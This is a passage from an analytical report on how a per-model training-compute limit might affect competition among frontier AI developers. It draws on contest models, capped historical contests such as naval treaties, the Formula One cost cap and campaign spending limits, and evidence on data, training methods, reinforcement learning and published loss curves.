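In the example with A and B, a limit of 2 units cuts average spending on compute from $6.25 billion to about $2 billion. Spending on other quality rises from nothing to about $4 billion. Total spending hardly falls, but the average quality of the two AI models drops from 5.1 units to 3.0, so a limit like this would slow progress.

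At other limits, total spending can rise or fall. It peaks at $10 billion with a limit of about 9 units, where the highest bid each developer can afford is the same and both compete hardest. Hausken (2020), in *Additive multi-effort contests with multiple investment opportunities*, found a similar pattern in contests where the lower bidder sometimes wins. Giving contestants a new, cheaper kind of effort lowers total spending if it increases the stronger contestant's advantage and raises total spending if it reduces that advantage.

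All of this assumes that other kinds of quality can replace compute. In *Multi-activity contests*, Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010) study the opposite case, in which a contestant's efforts are multiplied together. Someone who puts nothing into one activity gets nothing from the others, just as a developer with no chips gets nothing from excellent data. They found that restricting one activity increases total effort in the others only if the restriction makes the contest more even.

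With the same four costs and equal weight on the two kinds of effort, their formulas give A a 53% chance of winning without a restriction. If a restriction holds both developers to the same very small amount of compute, A's chance rises to 59%. Total spending falls from $5 billion to $2.4 billion because the developers don't spend the money they save on compute elsewhere. They also spend slightly less on other quality, since the contest is less even.

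Whether the efforts multiply or add up also affects who would support a limit. When they multiply, both developers earn more under the restriction, A by about $1.9 billion and B by about $0.7 billion. When they add up, a limit of 2 units raises A's expected profit from zero to $3.9 billion and reduces B's from $3.75 billion to zero, so B would have strong reason to oppose it. Even when both developers gain, the agreement may not hold without enforcement. Arbatskaya and Mialon show that each contestant is tempted to exceed an agreed cap when the prize is large, the cap is tight and the contest is close. A compute limit on frontier developers could easily meet all three conditions.

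Whether efforts add or multiply depends partly on how one measures them. The developer with the highest product of two efforts also has the highest sum of their logarithms. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, proved that a large class of contests, including multiplicative ones, become additive with this kind of change of scale. The costs have to change too. On the logarithmic scale, an effort with a constant cost per unit becomes one where each unit costs more than the last.

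The strongest assumption in the two-effort model is probably that other quality has a constant price, which lets a developer replace any amount of compute at the same rate. In practice, the first improvements to a dataset are likely to be cheaper than later ones. The faster the price rises, the more a compute limit will reduce total spending rather than shift it to other kinds of effort.

### Who leads in the unlimited kind of effort

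If the same developer leads in both kinds of effort, a limit may change very little. If the costs of other quality in the example are swapped, so that B's is 1 and A's is 2, B's chance of winning rises from 69% to 75%. If B's advantage there is smaller, with costs of 1 and 1.2, its chance falls to 58%. B remains the favourite in both cases, but under the limit the size of its lead depends only on the second kind of effort.

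If one developer leads in the limited kind of effort and another in the kinds that stay unlimited, a tight limit favours the second. This reversal, described above, may be less likely than the example suggests, because much of the unlimited effort also needs compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to develop and test better algorithms, and some of these involve training large models.

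A limit on each training run could free up compute for such work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), developers divide the compute they own among serving customers, capability research and safety research. If B used its spare chips for experiments and lowered its cost of other quality from 2 to 1.25, A's chance of winning would fall from 75% to 60%. If B lowered that cost to 0.8, it would be the favourite again, with a 60% chance.

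If neither developer leads in the unlimited kind of effort, each wins half the time, but they spend much more than they would under a rigid cap on all effort. Under that cap, they keep whatever part of the prize it prevents them from spending. When they can still compete on other aspects of quality at equal cost, on average they spend the whole $10 billion prize between them and neither makes a profit.

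A small head start can nearly decide a race under a rigid cap, but it matters very little when developers can still buy quality in other ways. Suppose A's permitted training run turns out half a unit better than B's, and both can buy other quality for $1 billion per unit. A's chance of winning is just over 50%, because B can make up the difference for $0.5 billion.

The rigid-cap result holds again if other effort is also capped. There may be too few good researchers to hire, for example, or too little time before a rival's release for another round of post-training. B then can't make up even a small deficit by spending more.

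## What decided other contests with binding caps

In the auction models, chance picks the winner at a cap if contestants can compete in only one way. Otherwise, the winner is whoever is best at what the cap leaves free. Real contests with caps offer a rough test of this. If chance decides them, nobody should be able to predict the winner, and past winners should be no more likely than their rivals to win again. If strengths outside the cap decide them, the same contestants should keep winning, and they should be better than their rivals at something the cap doesn't cover.

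### Cruisers under the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which set a total tonnage for each country's battleships and aircraft carriers. For cruisers, the fast, mid-sized warships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade, the treaty limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. In this respect the rule resembles a per-model compute limit.

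Most cruisers of the First World War displaced about half as much and carried 6-inch guns. After the treaty, all five navies built ships at or near the limit, so the maximum became the standard size. The new ships had similar armament, with eight to ten 8-inch guns each, but their designers used the tonnage differently. France's Duquesne class could reach about 34 knots but had almost no armour. Britain's Kent class was slower but had the range to patrol distant sea lanes. Japan's Myōkō class had ten guns, an armoured belt and twelve torpedo tubes.

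The Japanese ships carried so much partly because they were about a tenth over the limit. Italy's Zara class was further over, at more than 11,000 tons. American designers overestimated the weight of the Pensacola class, and the ships came out about 900 tons under the limit.

Navies also worked on what the treaty left out. It limited guns but not torpedoes, and Japan developed an oxygen-fuelled torpedo that far outranged those of its future enemies. When another treaty in 1930 limited the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns, Japan designed a large cruiser with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States answered with one that had fifteen 6-inch guns. Japan later left the treaty system and refitted those cruisers with 8-inch guns.

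These ships met in battle in the Second World War. Off Savo Island in August 1942, a Japanese force surprised Allied warships at night and sank four heavy cruisers, all close to the treaty limit, without losing a ship in the battle. Four of its five heavy cruisers belonged to classes smaller than the treaty allowed, but its crews had trained hard for night fighting and had better torpedoes. Two months later, at Cape Esperance, an American force with better radar surprised Japanese cruisers in the dark and sank one. Extra tonnage did little for Italy, which lost three of its four Zara-class cruisers in one night at Cape Matapan in 1941. A British torpedo bomber had crippled one, and radar had helped British battleships find the others.

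The limit did not cover torpedoes, training or radar, which supports the idea that a cap shifts the advantage to things it doesn't cover. But both night battles off Guadalcanal also depended on surprise, which is partly luck, and the winning side changed within two months.

The comparison with AI is loose, because cruisers rarely fought each other, and did so some twenty years after the treaty, while a new AI model competes with its rivals within days. The end of the treaties may be more instructive. They lapsed after 1936, and American shipyards then built cruisers of more than 13,000 tons in numbers Japan couldn't match. A compute limit would likewise hold back the developer with the most chips only while the limit lasted.

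### Formula One's cost cap

Formula One teams design and build their own cars, and for decades the richest could outspend everyone else. Since 2021 the governing body, the FIA, has capped what each team may spend on its car each year. Barretto (2026), in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*, gives the base amounts as $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023 to 2025. The cap rose to $215 million in 2026, but the increase roughly offsets costs that the cap used to leave out. It still excludes marketing, race travel, and the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid staff. Engine makers have a separate cap.

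The FIA also limits wind-tunnel tests and computer simulations of airflow, with tighter limits for teams higher in the championship. The top team gets 224 wind-tunnel runs in each of the year's six testing periods, while the bottom team gets 368 (Straw, 2026, *Why F1 is still a game of haves vs have nots*).

Even with this handicap, three teams have won every team title since the cap began:

| Season | Champion | Lead over second place, in points |
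|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Mercedes | 28 |
| 2022 | Red Bull | 205 |
| 2023 | Red Bull | 451 |
| 2024 | McLaren | 14 |
| 2025 | McLaren | 364 |
| 2026 | Mercedes | 142 when it clinched the title |

The 2026 figure comes from Wong (2026), *F1 Team Principals congratulate Mercedes on 2026 Constructors' Championship win*. The leads don't shrink over time, and some are very large. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, which would be almost impossible if the winner of each race were random.

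Formula 1's team title has changed hands more often under the cap, but rule changes may explain much of the difference. The reigning champion kept the title in three of the six capped seasons, compared with nine of the previous ten. Two of the three losses under the cap, in 2022 and 2026, came with new technical rules, as did the only loss in the previous ten seasons, in 2014. McLaren's win in 2024 was the only one under the cap to unseat a champion without a major rule change. *Mercedes wins both 2026 Formula 1 titles as Antonelli becomes champion* (Ashby, 2026) reports that Mercedes, which had won eight team titles in a row up to 2021, credits its return to the front to how its engineers used the 2026 rules. *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, a master's thesis by Foghsgaard and Nymand, examined races from 1998 to 2023 and found the cap's effect ambiguous.

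Formula 1 cars have become more alike. Motorsport Week's *FIA outline pros and cons to F1 cost cap* (2023) describes most of the field, apart from Red Bull, as separated by small margins, and attributes this to both the cap and the 2022 technical rules. In early 2026, Straw put four midfield teams 1.8 to 2.0% behind the fastest car over a single lap, yet the four biggest teams had taken 85% of the points. A 2% gap is small in engineering terms, but it adds up lap after lap, and the prizes depend on who finishes first. AI models could similarly converge while one developer kept releasing the best one.

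#### Why the big teams kept their lead

Straw attributes the big teams' advantage to what they spent before the cap. They had spent a decade or more building wind tunnels, simulators and large engineering staffs, and had long since solved problems that smaller teams were still working on. From 2021 to 2024 the FIA let the smallest teams spend $20 million on facilities beyond the normal allowance, compared with $6 million for Mercedes, Ferrari and Red Bull, but this was too little to close the gap. Straw expects the cap to take more than a decade to have its full effect.

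Teams with identical equipment can still perform differently. Formula 1's rules require a manufacturer to supply its customers with the same engine it uses itself and to let them run it the same way. Early in 2026, the manufacturers' own teams still did better because they understood the engine more deeply and had designed it together with the car. McLaren's titles with a Mercedes engine show that a customer can overcome this disadvantage. Two AI developers with the same chips and permitted compute could get different results for similar reasons.

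When contestants are level, something minor can decide the result. Lewis Hamilton of Mercedes and Max Verstappen of Red Bull began the last race of 2021 with equal points, and the race director's handling of a late safety-car period let Verstappen pass on the final lap to become drivers' champion. In 2026, McLaren and Red Bull were level on 456 points before the last race, and more than $10 million in prize money depended on which of them came third. *Final 2026 F1 championship standings after Abu Dhabi Grand Prix* (Coop, 2026) had McLaren one point ahead in the provisional result, and a penalty for one driver was enough to reverse the order. These two contests are the closest the capped era has come to a result decided by chance. The cap probably had little to do with the 2021 result, since the teams had largely carried their cars over from the year before.

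In a contest that close, even a small breach of the cap could matter. Red Bull exceeded the 2021 cap by about 1.6%, and its punishment was mild. It paid a $7 million fine, lost a tenth of its aerodynamic testing for a year and won the next two team titles. Formula One History's *F1 Cost Cap* nevertheless treats the punishment as proof that the cap is more than a formality.

The cost cap covers far more of a team's work than a compute limit would cover of an AI developer's. It includes research, design and manufacturing, whereas a per-model compute limit leaves experiments, data and staff unrestricted. The cap also comes with a testing rule that favours teams that are behind, while a compute limit is the same for everyone. If the leading teams could keep their advantage under these conditions, leading AI developers should find it easier to keep theirs. However, methods may spread faster in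 AI than in the sport, because a researcher who changes employer can take years of knowledge along, while a team catching up can need a new wind tunnel.

### Campaign spending limits

Elections provide stronger evidence, because there are thousands of them and some laws set different limits for places that are otherwise alike. Before Brazil's 2016 mayoral elections, a new law capped each candidate's spending at R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70% of the highest amount any candidate had spent in the same municipality in 2012, whichever was higher. The government then adjusted the two amounts differently for inflation. As a result, municipalities where the top spender in 2012 had spent just over R$142,857 had a cap of R$133,700, about a quarter higher than the R$108,039 cap in municipalities where the top spender had spent just under that amount.

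*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) compared municipalities just below that threshold with those just above it. Nobody in 2012 could have known about the threshold, so the two groups should differ only in their caps. Spending in 2016 bunched at R$108,039, though the cap did not bind in most municipalities.

The tighter cap attracted 0.26 more candidates per race, on an average of 2.9. Candidates were also less wealthy, with average assets about 40% higher under the looser cap. The tighter cap hurt sitting mayors most. Among those eligible for another term, the looser cap raised the re-election rate by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 23%, and their vote share by 6.6 points. Incumbents spent about R$10,300 more under the looser cap, while their challengers' total spending barely changed. The tighter cap therefore took away a spending advantage that challengers could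 not match.

Some of the competition moved to Facebook, where candidates under the tighter cap were 6 percentage points more likely to have a page and posted more often. Avis and colleagues also looked for hidden spending through donated goods and services or through the parties, and found no sign of it.

#### Popularity or luck

A lower re-election rate fits both predictions. Voters may have turned to candidates who were better at something other than raising money, or the results may have become harder to predict. Avis and colleagues separated money from other strengths by fitting a contest model in which candidates differ in how easily they raise money and in popularity, meaning how many votes they get from a given amount of spending. They estimate that incumbents are ahead in both on average, so the cap reduces an incumbent's lead, but an incumbent would still be the most likely winner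 if everyone spent the same.

The same paper also found that candidates who raise money cheaply tend to be less popular. A tighter cap therefore tends to elect candidates who are more popular and worse at fundraising. A compute limit could similarly favour a developer with better methods and less money.

This part of the evidence is weaker than the comparison between municipalities. The model estimates popularity from the votes in a single election that spending doesn't explain. A candidate who benefited from a rival's scandal the week before the vote would look popular. So the estimates can't separate a lasting advantage from good luck, the distinction that matters most for a race among AI developers.

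#### Britain since 1885

Parliament introduced British campaign spending limits in 1883, with a formula based on the number of voters and on whether a constituency was a county or a more urban borough. Later reforms changed the formula more for one type than for the other. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?* (Fouirnaies 2018) uses these reforms to compare how elections changed in the two types, with data on more than 58,000 candidates from 1885 to 2010.

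The effects were in the same direction as in Brazil. For each £100,000 added to the limit, in 2018 prices, 0.3 fewer candidates ran, the upper-class share of candidates rose by 10 percentage points, and incumbents' share of the money and votes rose by 10 to 15 points. The average limit was only £38,000, however, and if the effect is proportional, raising the limit by £10,000 would give incumbents 1 to 1.5 points more. With data extended to 2019, Fouirnaies (2020) found in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* that higher limits mainly disadvantaged Labour candidates and that most of the extra money went on advertising.

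British candidates spent an average of 75% of the spending limit between 1885 and 1911 but only a third of it in more recent elections, according to the economic research network CEPR. The later elections are therefore weaker evidence about a race in which everyone reaches the cap.

#### Why incumbents lost in politics but not in racing

The campaign studies are the best evidence that a cap can hurt the leader, but part of the reason may not apply to AI. Brazilian law doesn't let candidates save campaign money for the next election, so a spending limit restricts much of what money can do for them. An AI developer, like a Formula One team, has already turned past spending into equipment, staff and knowledge, and a limit on its next training run doesn't take those away.

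The effect on newcomers may apply better to AI. In simulations by Avis and colleagues, halving the cap from R$100,000 to R$50,000 cut the average incumbent's share of the vote by 6 percentage points, and half of that drop came from new candidates entering the race. A low compute limit would let more companies afford the largest permitted training run. They would threaten the leader in the same way only if they could also nearly match its data and training methods, which cost a newcomer much more than the run itself.

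## Data and training methods at equal compute

Two developers that each spend 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining can produce models of very different quality. Researchers usually express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the worse method would need to match the better one. If a developer has a gain of 2 over its rival, the rival would need a run twice the permitted size to match it.

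### How equal runs come out different

The easiest choice to put numbers on is how to divide the operations between model size and text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind proposed, in work known as Chinchilla after the model they trained, that pretraining loss follows

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. With constants that Epoch AI researchers refitted in 2024 (A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366), the best use of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a model of about 780 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens. Training a 250-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens uses the same compute, but a run with the best balance of parameters and tokens could reach the same loss with about 36% less compute. These figures are rough because the formula comes from much smaller runs.

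Developers often train a smaller model than the one that would give the best quality, because it costs about a third as much to run. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* estimates that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio. Under a compute limit, a developer that cared only about having the best model could gain some quality by training a larger one and accepting higher running costs.

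Architecture also affects how much a developer gets from the same compute. In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, a small routing network sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, so the model can hold more parameters for the same number of operations per token. Based on earlier literature, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this improves training efficiency by a factor of about 2. In their own experiments, a better optimizer (the procedure that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters) improved it by a factor of less than 2.

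Raw web pages contain a lot of duplicate, advertising and garbled text, so developers filter them, often with a small classifier that scores each page. Developers also decide how much code, mathematics or foreign-language text to include, and use models to write new text or rewrite existing text. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* attributes much of the recent improvement in efficiency to data, including synthetic data, but notes that the numbers may not support this. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

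### Contests with fixed compute

The cleanest evidence on data comes from *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a contest that fixed the model, the training code and the number of training tokens, and let entrants change only the data. It offered them 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. The contest had five sizes, from 412 million parameters and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

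At the largest size, a model trained on the organisers' own dataset scored 51% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered dataset from about the same time, scored 37%. A classifier that kept pages resembling clear answers to questions helped most. In a longer run, the organisers' model reached 64%, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute.

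Datasets that did well in small runs mostly did well in larger ones, although the largest contest run was more than 5,000 times smaller than the run in the worked example. The inventors published their dataset, so they didn't keep the advantage to themselves. Within five months, the Allen Institute for AI had used it for most of the pretraining text of its OLMo 2 models.

The nanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, fixes the result instead. Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes to just under 3 in about eight months. Part of the speedup came from faster code, which would help little under a limit on operations. But the number of training tokens also fell from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, so most of the improvement came from learning more from each token.

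Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, spread quickly. It set a speedrun record in October 2024. By February 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported that it roughly halved the compute needed to reach a given loss, and in July Moonshot released a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of it. But a new method can look much better than it is when it's compared with a weak baseline. When Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned the older optimizers more carefully, they found that the best new ones, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as the older ones for models of 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

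Newer contests again fix the compute budget. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, in spring 2026, allowed ten minutes of training on eight H100s and required the finished model to fit in 16 megabytes. The size limit rewarded compression tricks that are of little use to a frontier developer. In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* project, an AI agent edits the training code and each trial runs for five minutes. The agent found about 20 improvements in about two days. They also worked on a model twice as deep, cutting its training time by 11%.

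#### Data against methods

A September 2026 experiment by Dwarkesh Podcast comes closest to separating the effect of data from everything else. The experimenters took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations at equal compute, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

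The gains from better data and better training methods overlap. If they multiplied, using both would be worth about 44 times the compute. The measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. A developer that leads in both should therefore expect less than the product of its two advantages.

It is hard to know how much of this applies at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, but a large model can learn from nearly all the text available. It performs worse if aggressive filtering leaves so little text that training repeats the same pages dozens of times. Results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, which adds scientific papers, code and legal opinions to web text, scored lower than models trained on an older dataset, probably because the benchmarks mostly tested ordinary English prose. A developer competing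 for programmers would have ranked the two datasets differently.

### How fast efficiency improves

Outside the small contests, researchers have to infer progress from models that companies have released. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and modelled it as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's data and methods. They estimated k from families of models that share a recipe and differ in compute, and then measured how fast b rose at the frontier. With k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given score falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The range across the three families they used runs from 1 to 50.

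Other estimates are both lower and higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three earlier estimates of about 3× or 4× a year. Epoch AI's best guess is 10× a year once post-training is included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability and estimates 16× to 60× a year. This measures how quickly followers can catch up using less compute, which may not match the pace of progress at the frontier.

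These rates also determine how long a lead an advantage gives. If efficiency across the field improves by a factor of r each year, a developer with a compute-equivalent gain of g is ln(g)/ln(r) years ahead. The last column shows this lead for a gain of 2.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Lead from a gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public pretraining recipes and datasets, small models | 1.57 | 18 months |
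| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models | 6 (1 to 50) | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | 4 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at a given capability | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |

At the rates that seem most likely for frontier developers, a developer that gets twice as much out of each operation gains a lead of a few months. It has to keep finding such improvements to stay ahead.

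Ho and colleagues expect capability to rise by about 0.3 units a year at constant training compute, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. In late 2025, the top ten models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other. Using Ho and colleagues' value of k, that gap is equivalent to a 3.3-fold difference in compute, which is within the range of one year's gains from better data and methods.

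None of this measures the gaps between developers directly. Epoch AI notes that an earlier model by the same writer relied on the clearly false assumption that every lab had equally good software on any given date, and that correcting this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower. Companies rarely publish the information outsiders would need to measure these gaps better.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

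Many of the estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at any size of training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models by removing modern components from a Transformer, the standard kind of language model since about 2018, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most components individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The combined gain over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

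The benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers, by contrast, grew with compute. Epoch AI, describing the same experiments, estimates that the switch was worth 6.3 times as much compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was far less than the largest runs of that year, and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute another 3.7, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and leaves out most of the effect of better data.

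If they are right, the largest gains in the field's history no longer give any frontier developer an advantage, because every developer already uses Transformers and knows the Chinchilla rule. The remaining advantages are smaller improvements, better data and each company's unpublished findings.

A compute limit would also slow the improvement of training methods, because existing methods would no longer become more valuable through growth in training runs alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this growth in value with invented numbers, in which a sparse model cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

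Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ the next, and its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model. The new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company reruns them with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times. With figures like these, a compute limit would slow the improvement of methods but preserve most of it.

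The level of the limit may therefore affect who wins. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that scale-dependent methods have favoured developers with the most compute. A very low limit would reduce the benefit of those methods and might make careful data selection more important, which seems to help small models most. A limit near today's frontier would preserve the advantage of a developer whose methods work best in large runs.

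### What Anthropic disclosed about its own runs

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the strongest indication so far that methods can matter more than the size of the run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan said most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. This report's worked example, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be an ordinary run by that standard. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training.

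*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes Kaplan's reasoning more fully. He wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

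IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit at that level would therefore have constrained few of them, and the company might have lost little. How much its rivals would have lost is unknown. According to the same article, McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers but can't see their figures, which companies keep secret for competitive reasons. He acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's own figures put it at a competitive disadvantage.

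"Most Claude models" is loose, since it includes the smaller and cheaper ones. A commenter in the thread started by backslashN makes an informed guess that the largest, Fable and Mythos, did exceed 10²⁶, and that methods new in 2026 are worth a factor of about 3. Anthropic also published pretraining losses, which fell from 0.279 for a February 2025 model to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Outsiders can't tell how much of that fall came from better methods without knowing the compute used for each model.

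The companies' published loss curves can't be used to rank them. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, and Cotra and Denain explain that OpenAI uses a sample of its own code. For the best comparison, an outside evaluator would test several companies' pretrained models on the same hidden text and have access to figures for the compute each one used.

### Data anyone can get and data only one developer holds

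Most pretraining text is available to any company with enough money. Anyone can download Common Crawl, and publishers can license the same archive more than once. Reddit sold access to its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024. Such data gives a developer an advantage over those that can't afford it, but not over an equally rich rival. Rivals can also buy expert-written answers from the same data vendors unless a contract is exclusive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and much of that money goes to suppliers that can work for anyone.

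A secret filter for public text can last longer than a licence, but it is a training method, so a competitor can find an equally good one by trial and error. Dwarkesh Podcast credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past dataset improvements are the sort that automated researchers could discover just by running tests.

Developers hold some data that rivals cannot buy. Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Every developer has its own code and records of past experiments, and some have data from their users. Established companies may also hold copies of websites that have since blocked AI crawlers. No public experiment has trained two frontier models at equal compute, one with such data and one without, so estimates of its value rest largely on judgement.

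Exclusive text probably lowers overall pretraining loss only slightly. A collection of 100 billion tokens would make up 0.5% of the 20 trillion in the worked example, and most of what a model would learn from it about language and the world is available elsewhere. Exclusive text could matter much more in a narrow field where public text is scarce. For a developer trying to automate AI research, the most valuable private data may be its own code and its records of failed experiments, since companies publish little of either.

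Synthetic data is also exclusive, because a developer can have its best unreleased model write or correct training text for the next one, and rivals can't use that model until it is released, if it ever is. With enough chips, the developer can also generate many candidate texts and keep only the best. Unless the limit counts the compute spent on this, a developer with more chips can make better data and so train a better model at the same nominal training compute. Dwarkesh Podcast did not test synthetic data, and how far it can replace new human text is an open question. If it works well, it is the most likely source of a lasting advantage in pretraining, because each good model helps make the data for the next.

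## Post-training and running models for longer

Two developers can build very different products from equally good pretrained models. Since 2024, post-training and longer reasoning have together produced large capability gains with almost no change in pretraining loss. Their importance at a compute limit would depend on which of them the limit covers.

### How reinforcement learning improves a fixed model

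A model might write 16 attempts at a maths problem with a known answer. The attempts differ because the software chooses each token partly at random. A grader scores correct attempts 1 and wrong ones 0. If four are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. Training repeats this over thousands of problems. Developers call a set of tasks, together with its tools and grader, an environment. The grader for programming tasks can run tests on the code, and the grader for essays is usually another model.

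In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. The pretrained model therefore has to be able to solve the problem sometimes. If it solves a hard problem once in 50 tries, 28% of its batches of 16 contain a correct attempt. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, only 1.6% do. A developer with a better pretrained model therefore gains more from the same reinforcement learning, so the benefits of pretraining and reinforcement learning partly multiply.

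Reinforcement learning can produce very large gains. Epoch AI gives the example of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When reinforcement learning began, the model solved 10% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American school students. After 8,000 steps, it solved 71%. This stage used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

### Why longer reasoning helps

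A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, however hard the question is. A model that has to answer immediately can therefore do only a fixed amount of work. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can use each result in the next step, check its work and start again after a mistake. Reinforcement learning strengthens these habits because attempts in which the model catches its own errors are more often correct.

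A developer can also have a model attempt the same problem several times in parallel. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one correct answer. The developer still needs a way to identify a correct answer, which is easy for code that can be checked with tests but hard for legal advice.

OpenAI's first reasoning models combined extra post-training with longer reasoning on each question. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. The share of correct answers rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. But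 o1-high reasoned for longer on each question, so the training doesn't explain the whole gain.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

The loss curves that OpenAI published in November 2026 and Anthropic in December are the closest thing to a natural experiment on this. Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss and different capabilities must differ in something that came later. Kaplan measured capability with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same scores for the older models, to within rounding.

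| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
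| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

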